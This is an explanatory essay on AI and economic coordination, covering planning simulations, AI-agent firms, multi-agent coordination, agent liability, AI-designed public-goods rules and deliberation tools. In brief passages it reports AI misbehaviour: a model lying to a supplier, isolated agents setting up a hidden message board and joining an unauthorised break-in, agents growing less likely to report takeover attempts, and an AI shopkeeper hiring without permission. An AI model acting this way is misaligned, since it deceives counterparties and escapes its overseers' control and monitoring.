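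Fernández Salguero argues that the result does not show planning to be superior, because the simulation favours the planner in several ways. The program assigns only 140 firms at random to 150 industries. In a typical simulated economy, 61 industries have no firm, and none can move in to fill the gap, as one surely would in a real market. The planner knows how industries depend on one another, while firms don't use this information or even buy inputs. The planner also tries to cover at least 94 per cent of demand for essential goods, which the program scores, while the market has no comparable emergency reserves or rationing. The program sets the planner's rights violations to zero in advance. It also counts all 125 tonnes of steel as available to users, although making the steel uses up 25 of them.

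The simulation does support Lange on one point, the feasibility of the calculation. Solving the equations for 2,600 industries took less than a hundredth of a second. A real economy has far more products, but calculation is no longer the main obstacle to plans of this simple kind.

### False reports

A planner depends on information from people who may gain by misleading it. Suppose the pump factory's manager claims that a pump needs 2.5 tonnes of steel instead of 2. The best plan on those figures is about 13 pumps and 67 boilers, worth 173 points instead of 180. The manager meets the target and has almost 7 tonnes of steel left over for emergencies or private deals. The lie also lowers the shadow price of steel from 1 to 0.67, so other factories that rely on this price will waste steel.

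Kantorovich said that good planning depends on giving people a personal interest in complete and correct information, and that this is hard to arrange. The simulation tests this incentive on participants who exaggerate their needs by 15 to 140 per cent. An auditor catches 91 per cent of them, and on average they lose by lying. But the auditor already has an independent estimate close to the truth, and nobody can bribe it. The participants also exaggerate at random and never look for the most profitable lie. Fernández Salguero therefore treats the result as a check that the penalties are large enough, not as proof that people would gain by being honest.

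AI could make lying harder by comparing a factory's reports with sensor readings, electricity use and the records of similar factories, but it could also help managers invent more plausible lies. Replacing the managers with AI agents might not help, since an agent told to maximise its own factory's results has the same motive to lie. Claude Fable 5 has lied to a supplier in a simulated business. Firms in a market lie too, but a buyer who suspects a supplier can often switch to another.

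### New products

Linear programming chooses among products and methods that somebody has already listed. It can calculate how many pumps and boilers to make, but it can't find a heater that replaces both if nobody has listed it. Lange noticed a related problem, that demand for television sets appeared only after somebody had created a television industry. He took this as a reason to plan long-term investment, because present prices give little information about products that don't exist yet. But the planner has the same problem, because there are no records of what people would pay for those products.

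In a market, many people can bet their own money on an idea that most experts reject, and they go bankrupt if buyers reject it too. A planner could imitate this by funding rival teams, but it would have to close down the ones that failed. Mises also thought state enterprises were under no pressure to improve. The simulation can't show whether this would work, because nobody in it invents anything.

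AI may be a better inventor than any planning office has been. But AlphaEvolve could improve Google's scheduling rule only because a simulation scored every attempt. For a new kind of food or furniture, the only reliable score comes from customers who are free not to buy it, so even a superhuman planner would probably keep shops.

### Who sets the objective

In the pump example, lowering a boiler's value from 2 points to 1 is enough to make the best plan 50 pumps and no boilers. A better computer will find this plan faster, but it can't determine which value is right for people who need heating.

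In a market, people settle the question by spending, which gives rich people's wishes more weight. Prices also leave some things out. Mises gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a beautiful waterfall, a loss that appears in nobody's accounts except through fewer tourists. A planner could put a value on the waterfall, but somebody would have to choose that value, and everyone would have to live with the choice. The simulation handles disagreement over such values by trying many weights. Fernández Salguero objects that adding everything up allows enough extra output to make up for violations of rights, and suggests ruling out plans that break basic rights before comparing the rest.

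### More capable planners in a more complex economy

Firms would have AI as well as the planner. They would use it to design more products, change them more often and write more complicated contracts, all of which would give the planner more to keep track of. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility briefly, and their condition shows its effect. If AI raises the number of cafés headquarters can handle from 20 to 200 while the chain grows from 100 cafés to 1,000, λ still has to be above 6, so the tenfold increase in capacity would not lower the threshold.

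Complexity doesn't have to grow that fast in every industry. Steel, wheat and electricity come in far fewer varieties than software or clothing, so a planner might keep up with them while falling behind on other products. Governments at war have often planned only part of the economy, taking control of fuel and metals and leaving much of the rest to private firms.

### Concentrated power

A single planner's mistake affects everybody, whereas separate firms tend to make different mistakes and can copy whoever did best. A planner that controls every job and every supply of paper or computing power can also punish its critics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry about such concentrated power even without a planned economy. Very large companies can afford more lobbying, and if their AI systems also select the news people read, they can influence what voters believe. People who no longer make decisions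 at work may have less reason to get the education that helps them take part in politics. But Goldfarb points out that spreading powerful AI widely would also be dangerous, because more people could use it to carry out cyberattacks or obtain advanced weapons.

The Soviet Union showed how concentrated power can harm planning. Under Stalin, anyone who said openly that the economy was wasteful took a great personal risk, according to Gardner, and in 1943 Kantorovich gave up economics because it had become too dangerous. By then he had largely finished a book on how to plan better, which was not published until 1959.

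## Companies made of AI agents: Google DeepMind's model

A firm is a small planned economy. A factory manager tells a machinist what to make instead of outbidding other buyers for the machinist's time each morning. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. A larger firm can divide work more finely, and a firm without rivals can charge high prices, so owners have reason to keep expanding. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) trace the usual answer, that coordinating people gets harder as a firm grows, to Coase and his contemporary Austin Robinson. But Hadfield and Koh think the obstacles may be specific to humans. People talk slowly, know more than they can put into words, and mostly dislike work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers may be able to train them not to shirk.

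In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind turned this idea into a mathematical model. They use it to explain how AI could match experts at so many tasks while changing the economy so little. They argue that AI systems are already very skilled but still work together poorly. They stress that the model's results follow from its assumptions and are not forecasts.

### Skill and coordination

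The model separates competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers build on one another's work. In the paper's main example, firms need both coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. If a firm's members average a at coding and b at writing, its competence is

L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

This average depends mostly on the lower score, because extra coding skill does little to make up for weak writing. A coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8 because of their low writing score. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each task, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would be more competent than any of these people working alone. But a firm made only of copies of this AI would still have a competence of 4, below the mixed human firm's 5, because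 every copy has the same weaknesses.

Coordination, c, determines how output per worker changes with the number of workers, m:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. When c is below 1, the last factor shrinks as the firm grows, because each person has more colleagues to keep up with. On a logarithmic scale, one more worker adds about 1.75/(1 + m)² through the middle factor and takes away about (1 − c)/(1 + m) through the last. The two are equal, and output per worker is highest, when

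m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

| Coordination (c) | Best firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | about 16 |
| 0.97 | about 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

At a coordination of 0.75, twelve coders produce 59.5 units in two firms of six but only 57.2 in one firm of twelve. In the model, the best size for a firm doesn't depend on its workers' competence, so workers ten times as skilled would make a firm ten times as productive but no larger. Raising coordination from 0.97 to 0.99, by contrast, triples the best size.

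The example also includes coordinators, who score only 1 at each task but have a coordination of 0.97. They would rank last in a test of individual workers. A coordinator would earn 0.70 alone but earns 2.41 in a firm of seven, because it makes the other six members more productive. Imas and colleagues concede that the exact formula is somewhat ad hoc, and they prove their main results under more general assumptions.

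### Four kinds of AI

The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. They can sell to a very large market, where buyers will take almost any quantity, or to a niche market, where buyers want no more than 200 units even if they are free. Firms can run any number of AI copies at a cost of 1 each. Wages are measured on the same scale as that cost, and a person who doesn't work for a firm gets 0.25.

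Imas and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI. Minimal AGI at least matches the average person, working alone, in competence and coordination. Supercompetent AI is better than everyone at both tasks but has a coordination of 1 or less. Supercooperative AI has a coordination above 1 but is no better at the tasks than the best people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is better than everyone at both tasks and has a coordination above 1.

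| | AI's task skill | AI's coordination | Best size of an AI firm | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | no limit | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | no limit | 0.27 | 0.25 |

With minimal AGI, AI firms of about seven copies enter both markets. The price in the large market falls by a third and wages fall too, but everyone keeps their job. With supercompetent AI, each copy produces about seven times as much, and firms stay the same size. Coordinators now earn more than specialists, because they raise the output of very productive AI copies.

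Supercooperative AI is no better at coding and writing than minimal AGI, but it changes the economy more. One giant AI firm takes over the large market, and its cost per unit approaches zero as it grows. The niche market is too small for such a firm, so human and mixed firms survive there, but about half the coordinators' work disappears. With ASI, both coordinators are out of work. All twelve specialists still have jobs in all four cases. An AI that is better at everything still costs 1 per copy, so people can compete by accepting low pay. Imas and colleagues describe only an ASI that has just crossed the threshold and don't claim that these jobs would survive further improvement.

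Prices fall roughly in proportion to specialists' wages, so specialists can still buy about as much output. Before AI, a specialist's wage of 4.15 buys about 14 units at a price of 0.3. With supercompetent AI, the wage falls to 0.39 and the price to about 0.028, so the wage still buys about 14 units. Specialists become poorer only in terms of things that AI doesn't make cheaper, which in a real economy would include land. Their living standards would depend on how much of their spending goes on such things.

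Job losses can also come suddenly. Suppose people can get 1 outside these firms instead of 0.25, and the AI scores 4 at both tasks. As its coordination rises from 0.80, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until it reaches about 0.852. AI firms then become cheaper than human firms, and all twelve jobs disappear at once. The AI's scores at coding and writing stay the same throughout, so tests of individual skill would give no warning. In another version of the model, people and AI work in the same firm, which replaces its specialists gradually as the AI's skill rises from 3 to 3.3. A real economy has many kinds of firm with different costs, which would probably spread even the sudden losses over time.

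### How well AI agents work together today

In the tests that Imas and colleagues cite, output grew roughly as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the agents raised output by only 40–60 per cent. A giant AI firm needs a power above 1, which means that doubling the agents more than doubles output. The estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is a main reason for using many agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) fits similar curves to benchmark results and finds the data too limited to establish a scaling law.

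Imas and colleagues also cite worse results. Teams of agents failed at 41–87 per cent of tasks, often because they lost information when passing work on or did not check the work. Adding agents lowered performance by 39–70 per cent on plans whose steps had to be done in order. In *AgentFugue* (2026), sharing findings made each copy of an agent more accurate, but the benefit levelled off at about five copies. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) attribute such diminishing returns to extra agents often repeating what others have contributed. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, developers often use several agents where one would do better.

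Training can improve coordination between AI agents. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to run a small company. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists, who share files and talk on a message board. Every copy gets the same reward, based on the group's result. The trained company scored 39.0 per cent on a test of advanced mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8 per cent for a single copy. Two models without this training mostly did worse as companies than alone.

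The company's average lead over a single copy was only 3.6 percentage points, and it had no advantage in coding. When a single copy was allowed to write as much text as the whole company, the lead shrank by about four-fifths. The clearest benefit was speed, since the company reached similar scores in about a third of the time. This could be worth a lot to a firm, because customers may pay more for a faster answer.

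Large groups of agents have also completed some very big jobs. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, though mathematicians had expected it to take years. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People occasionally suggested priorities but, according to Anthropic, wrote no mathematics.

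The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a Columbia platform that maps all the theorems and how they depend on one another. An agent could see what still needed proving, search for results to reuse, and work without knowing what most of the others were doing.

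The Fermat project was unusually easy to divide. Each theorem had an exact statement, and Lean rejected any faulty proof before another agent could build on it. Software offers a similar check, since a program either runs or doesn't. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The project cost about $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system. Few firms can divide all their work like this. When a marketing team misunderstands what the engineers have built, no program flags the error, and the firm may not find out until customers complain.

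Better coordination among agents may not benefit their owner. Imas and colleagues describe a security test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared storage area, turned it into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Zarov and colleagues found that as training went on, their agents still refused almost all harmful requests but became less likely to report takeover attempts and cyberattacks to people. The model in *Organizing Intelligence* uses a single number for coordination, which doesn't separate how well agents work for a firm from how well they work with one another.

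### Is poor coordination the reason for the small effect so far?

Some early evidence on firms fits the model. Firms should get smaller while AI is skilled but coordinates poorly, because one manager with AI can do more. Imas and colleagues cite research showing that start-ups built around AI employ 25 per cent fewer people than similar firms and have fewer layers of management. But other theories make the same prediction. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the best size for a human team falls from 100 to 18 as AI improves, for reasons largely unrelated to how well agents cooperate.

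AI agents also have trouble with long jobs when they work alone. Imas and colleagues cite another result in which models completed 67 per cent of professional tasks that needed a single answer but only 24 per cent of those with many steps. A firm has little reason to use many agents together if it can't trust one with a week's work. Coordination is therefore probably only part of the explanation. If coordination were the main explanation, single agents that could reliably do a week's work would still change the economy little until they learned to work in groups.

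### Agents that bid for work

Coase contrasted firms, where managers give orders, with markets, where people respond to prices. The Avalon company has a boss, but AI agents can also coordinate through prices. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes Economy of Minds, an experiment at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which 10 to 17 agents share a task and no one is in charge.

At each stage, agents estimate how useful they would be and bid virtual money for the right to act. Agents whose actions help complete the task earn money and can act more often, while those that keep getting in the way lose money and may eventually have to leave. On a mathematics problem, for example, an agent that is good at algebra would learn to bid high when an equation needs solving and to hold back when the answer only needs checking. As in Hayek's account of the tin market, prices convey knowledge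 that no central manager has.

On one set of mathematics problems, the group got 15.9 per cent right at first and 57 per cent after practice, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single agent using the same language model, Llama 3.1. Most of the group's improvement therefore only made up for its bad organisation at the start. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auction, so the rules contributed to the gain. The researchers have not yet compared the group with a single agent given the same amount of computing, and Llama 3.1 is an old model. A newer one might gain less from the auction, or might use it better.

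### Large firms and market power

*Organizing Intelligence* leaves out most of the danger of a giant firm. In its model, an outsider could take over the whole industry by offering customers and workers a better deal, so every firm only breaks even and any saving from larger firms goes to customers and workers. In reality, a new entrant would usually have to start small.

The model's formula gives an idea of how much this matters. When coordination is above 1, a very large firm's cost per unit falls in proportion to

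Q^(1/c − 1)

where Q is its output. If c is 1.05, an entrant with a tenth of the giant's output has costs about 12 per cent higher. If c is 1.60, its costs are about 2.4 times as high. Suppose ten equal firms each make a product for $2.40 and sell it at that price. If they merge and c is 1.60, the cost falls to about $1. The merged firm could keep charging $2.40 without attracting a rival of the old size, and its owners would get the entire saving. It might charge even more if possible rivals feared a price war. With c at 1.05, it would have much less room to raise its price, but the merger would also save much less.

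Society still gains in this example, because the same output takes less than half the resources, and a government could tax some of the profit or regulate the price. Customers gain directly only if the firm lowers its price, which it may do if the cut would bring in many more sales.

Hadfield and Koh describe another advantage for the firm that grows first. Agents produce data as they work, which the firm can use to improve them, copying each improvement to every agent it runs. An entrant with no customers has no such data. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, point out that if only a few suppliers control the AI, they can raise costs for every firm that depends on it. This can't happen in the Google DeepMind model, because anyone can rent as many copies of the AI as they want at a fixed price.

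Imas and colleagues expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a single firm from taking over. They also find that if coordination kept improving, firms would shrink again without losing any control over their markets, because they would need fewer and fewer agents to supply everything customers wanted.

A firm staffed by copies is also vulnerable to shared mistakes. If a hundred human buyers each misjudge one supplier in a hundred, their errors mostly fall on different suppliers, whereas a hundred copies of one agent may all trust the same bad supplier at once. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", which trading programs probably made worse. About $1 trillion of market value disappeared in 15 minutes.

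### Identity, liability and records

Markets work partly because the law can identify people and firms and hold them to their promises. In the United States, a company has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts. AI agents have no equivalent, and Hadfield and Koh argue that they will need one. A steelmaker that receives an order from an unknown agent can't tell whether anybody will pay.

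One option is to register each agent to a person or company responsible for whatever it does. But courts seldom hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and an agent told to "make $1 million" may do many things its owner never imagined. Ordinary agency law also binds an employer only to acts within an agent's actual or apparent authority. For example, when Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office, tried to hire a security guard without permission, the guard might have had trouble claiming wages.

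The other option is to treat an agent as a legal person, as the law already treats corporations. It could then sue and be sued in its own name. The agent would need assets of its own that a court could seize. Otherwise, a cheated supplier would win the case and get nothing. An owner might also put very little money into an agent and let it take large risks with other people's money.

Records of past behaviour would help firms decide which agents to trust. The records would be worthless if agents could erase them, but a lifetime ban for one broken contract would punish an honest mistake as harshly as fraud. Old records can also keep customers with a few established agents, so Hadfield and Koh consider whether some should expire to make it easier for new firms to enter.

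For risky work such as law, finance or running power grids, governments could license agents as they license human professionals, or restrict them to approved platforms that regulators can monitor. To set sensible standards, regulators would need unusual access to AI companies. They can judge a car by testing it, but an AI model's behaviour depends on training data and methods that companies keep secret, and outsiders can't afford to rebuild a leading model. Hadfield and Koh present most of this as questions for economists and lawyers to work out.

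These rules would also affect how large firms become. A manufacturer might buy a supplier because checking and enforcing contracts with it costs too much. If registered agents with reliable records could check and enforce those contracts cheaply, the two companies could cooperate without merging. AI could make giant firms easier to run but also less necessary, and good public registers and courts would favour smaller firms.

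## Paying for public goods and reaching agreement with AI's help

Reliable courts and public registers are public goods because they would help every firm that deals with AI agents, including firms that paid nothing towards them. Governments usually fund public goods with taxes, but people still have to agree on what to fund and how much each should pay. AI could design better rules for sharing costs and benefits or draft compromises, and researchers have tried both with thousands of people. AI could also bargain on people's behalf, but this is still mostly a proposal.

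### The free-rider problem

Four people each have $10 and may put any part of it into a common pot. An organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. If everyone gives $10, the pot grows from $40 to $80 and each person gets $20. If one person gives nothing, the others' $30 becomes $60 and everyone gets $15, so the free rider ends up with $25 and the other three with $15 each. If nobody gives, each keeps $10.

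Each dollar put in the pot becomes two dollars, but the giver gets back only 50 cents. Whatever the others do, each person earns more by giving less, even though all four would be better off if everyone gave. A different rule for dividing the pot might help, but making the players cleverer wouldn't, because keeping the money is already a selfish player's best move.

### A rule that players voted for

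In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues used AI to search for such a rule. Groups of four played an online version of the game in which the pot grew by 60 per cent. If the pot was shared equally, players got back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in. One player received 10 coins every round, and the other three received equal amounts, either 10 coins each or fewer.

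DeepMind's researchers compared the AI's rule with three standard ones. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and gives 5, while the others have 4 coins each and give them all. The 17 coins in the pot become 27.2.

| How the rule divides the pot | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players gave | 3.9 | 7.8 |

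With equal shares, people gave less and less as the game went on. The second rule stops free riding but doesn't address the unequal start. The third rule encouraged poorer players to give more, but rich players' contributions didn't grow. Under that rule, a rich player who gives 5 coins gets only 3.9 back.

To find a better rule, the researchers recorded how people played and trained neural networks to imitate them. A learning program then tested rules on these virtual players and adjusted the rules to win more of their votes. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a last paid game.

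The AI's rule won 66 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against the second rule and 54.5 per cent against the third. In the most unequal groups, it had no reliable lead over the third rule. In a separate test, it won 63 per cent of the votes against human referees. These were former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they received.

The winning rule looked much like the third, except that it paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. The researchers also trained a version on virtual players that only maximised their own earnings. That version paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who had most of the votes. When real people played under it, the rich player soon stopped giving and the whole group earned less. To work well, the AI needed an accurate picture of how people behave as well as good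 optimisation.

The participants were British and American internet users who earned at most £8, and they got their starting coins by chance. People might be less willing to redistribute money they had worked for. A rule that maximises votes may also treat a minority badly. In this game the minority was the one rich player, but in a real country it could be a small, poor community. Koster and colleagues say their results do not support "AI government", and they would leave elected representatives to decide which policies to adopt.

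### A shared pool that can run out

Taking too much from a fishery or forest today leaves less for everyone tomorrow. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues studied this in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), with a pool of 200 flowers. Each round, a manager hands out flowers to four players, who keep some and return the rest. The number returned grows by 40 per cent, so a player who gets 14 and returns 10 leaves the pool as full as before. The pool can't hold more than 200 flowers, and if it runs out it never recovers.

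Simple rules for the manager failed in opposite ways. When the manager gave everyone the same amount, free riders usually emptied the pool, and only 5 per cent of games reached the last of the 40 rounds with all four players still taking part. When the manager gave players flowers in proportion to what they had just returned, anyone who once returned nothing got nothing from then on. Of these games, 60 per cent reached the last round, but none with all four players still taking part.

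An AI manager trained to maximise the players' total earnings raised them by about 150 per cent over the proportional rule, and spread them more evenly. It cut off free riders too, but typically for one to five rounds before offering them a generous share to return. It shared more equally when the pool was full than when it was low.

The researchers turned this behaviour into a formula. The manager hands out a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned, where

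w = (R / 200)²²

and R is the number of flowers in the pool. With 150 flowers, only about 0.2 per cent goes out equally. With 190 it is about a third, and with 200 it is everything. In its first test the formula did about as well as the AI. A retrained AI later earned the players somewhat more, but with more inequality, and the players preferred the formula, which they found fairer and easier to understand. As with the job-scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google, people can read this one before they decide to use it.

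The manager in the game controls every flower, but a fishing authority can't withhold fish from a boat already at sea, so it would need inspections and fines as well as a good formula. The players also couldn't talk to one another, as people can in real life. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented many communities that look after shared forests and fisheries under rules they made themselves.

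### Drafting statements that a group can accept

In both games, everybody wanted money. People who argue about immigration or the voting age often want different things, and no formula for sharing a pot will settle their disagreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that searches for wording such people can jointly endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

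Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system then runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings as votes. The members rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, and the system uses these criticisms to produce a revised set of drafts.

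To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues chose one person in each of 75 groups to act as mediator, gave them some training and paid them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The researchers think the machine's speed matters more, since it takes seconds where a person takes minutes. In principle it could also handle hundreds of opinions at once, though they tested it only with small groups.

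People's own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in every fifth group. It didn't rise when people only read and rated one another's opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, and the machine's revised statements gave their opinions a weight of about 36 per cent.

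The team repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. Views shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but views on Brexit didn't shift.

Endorsing a statement doesn't commit anyone to paying for what it proposes, however. Five people may all agree that their town needs a better hospital and still disagree about whose taxes should rise. The system also doesn't check facts, so it can turn a shared misconception into a well-written consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from a critic, Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. People may learn more from an argument that ends in clear disagreement than from a statement they can all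 endorse.

AI can also prepare people to argue with each other directly. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some participants first talked through their own views with a chatbot that helped them reflect without steering them. Their later discussions were 0.31 standard deviations better than those of people who had not reflected beforehand, which means a typical discussion after reflection would be better than roughly 62 per cent of those without it. The benefit was largest in groups that disagreed.

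Some governments already use such tools. In 2025 about a tenth of the population of Bowling Green, Kentucky, helped plan the city's future through meetings and an online platform, and AI helped summarise the comments. But Weinberg (2026), of the research institute Carnegie California, argues that democratic institutions still lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation well. Some citizens may also choose not to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they already distrusted AI.

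Even citizens who are willing to deliberate have limited time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a faster mediator doesn't save participants the work of reading, writing and coming back as the discussion develops. Its remedy is to let AI representatives deliberate for them.

### Agents that bargain over noise and pollution

Representatives of this kind could also make deals. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates with other people's agents. The idea builds on Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

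Suppose a band would pay up to $60 to rehearse until midnight, and each of its 20 neighbours would accept $2 to put up with the noise. The band could pay them $40 in total and still be $20 better off. If reaching agreement with each neighbour costs $3 in time and trouble, negotiating costs $60, which is more than the $20 gain, so no deal is made. If AI agents can do it for five cents a neighbour, negotiating costs $1 and the deal goes ahead.

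Krier applies this to traffic, among other things. A delivery lorry's agent might find that residents of one street, where a child has asthma, charge a high fee for diesel fumes. It would pay the fee or take another route. A woman in labour on her way to hospital could pass free. Ten thousand residents near a factory could form a coalition almost at once and name a single price for accepting more pollution. At present, organising so many people is often too expensive.

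In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to cut transaction costs so much that people will make deals nobody attempts today. The British research agency ARIA has a programme on the subject. In its founding document, Obadia (2026) envisions agents as people's "faithful representatives".

An agent can only follow the preferences it knows. Shahidi and colleagues note that a house seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from schools to the style of the building, so the buyer's agent has much more to get wrong. They also warn of congestion. When applications and offers take no effort to send, people can send thousands, and the recipients can no longer tell who is serious.

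Tomašev and other Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2025 that societies could use such markets to pursue collective goals, in what they call "mission economies". For example, a government might pay agents for every tonne of pollution they remove from a river and let them find the best contractors. Someone still has to fund the work, and everyone along the river would prefer that others pay.

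### What cheap bargaining cannot fix

A deal can fall through even when negotiating takes no time, effort or money, because each side can gain by hiding what it would accept. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for an old bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $70. Any price in between would suit both. But the seller may hold out for $75, hoping the buyer will pay it, or the buyer may refuse to go above $35.

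In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem without outside money. When each side knows only its own limit and neither can be sure in advance that a worthwhile deal exists, any such procedure will sometimes fail to produce a worthwhile trade.

In the bicycle example, the buyer has no reason to understate their limit if the price doesn't depend on what they say, so they should pay $40, the seller's limit. By the same logic, the seller should receive $70, the buyer's limit. Somebody else must therefore add $30 to give both sides a reason to be honest. If both limits are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, a trade is worthwhile half the time. Without a subsidy, even the best possible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's, which happens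 28 per cent of the time. The trades it misses are the less valuable ones, so the loss is about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

The theorem still applies when agents are faster or cleverer, because it concerns what each side knows and wants. AI could reduce the secrecy, for example if both sides let a trusted program inspect their records. But people have good reason to refuse, since a seller whose lowest acceptable price leaks out is likely to get only that price. Competition is a better remedy, because a single seller can't gain much by bluffing when hundreds of similar bicycles are for sale. That remedy isn't available to the band, which has only one set of neighbours.

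Public goods become harder to fund as more people are involved. Suppose a park would cost $20,000 and be worth $50 to each of 1,000 residents. If everyone pledged $20, the town could build it. But one pledge hardly affects whether the park goes ahead, so an agent that serves only its owner's interests will report that its owner doesn't care for parks. A more capable agent would be better at free riding. The town can instead tax everyone $20, which works because it is compulsory, but residents who never visit the park also have to pay.

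Holdouts can block a project that needs everyone's consent. Suppose a developer would pay up to $200,000 to put up an ugly building next to ten homes. Nine owners would accept $5,000 each and the tenth wants $50,000, so $95,000 would satisfy them all. If each owner gets whatever they ask for, all ten have reason to exaggerate. Krier suggests that the owners privately state their minimums and all receive the same price, so that most of them gain nothing by exaggerating. But the lowest price all ten would accept is $50,000 each, and the project fails because the $500,000 total is more than the developer would pay.

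Krier would also tax owners on the value they claim. At 2 per cent a year, an owner who falsely claimed that a house was worth $10 million would owe $200,000 a year. This would deter bluffing, but it would also tax people who honestly value their homes highly, and those with little money might have to claim less than their home is worth to them.

Somebody must also decide who starts with which rights. The band rehearses whether it has a right to make noise or the neighbours have a right to quiet, but the neighbours get $40 only if they have the right to quiet. Starting wealth also affects the outcome. If residents have to pay to keep lorries away, a rich household that finds them mildly annoying can outbid a poor one whose child has asthma. If the poor household has a right to clean air, it may sell that right cheaply because it needs the cash.

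Krier acknowledges this and would leave the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics. Krier also proposes subsidised agents for poor people and, on matters such as a neighbourhood's character, equal votes instead of bids. The state would still enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic risks, such as engineered pathogens, that no payment could make acceptable. Bargaining through AI agents would therefore settle many small disputes but leave the most contentious questions to politics.

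### Who should decide

In November 2026 leading figures in AI argued publicly over whether people should one day let superintelligent systems settle such questions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to these systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had earlier said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided less well.

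Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his earlier remarks. The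 three executives' public positions are similar, since all of them say they want people to govern and all of their companies are automating more work.

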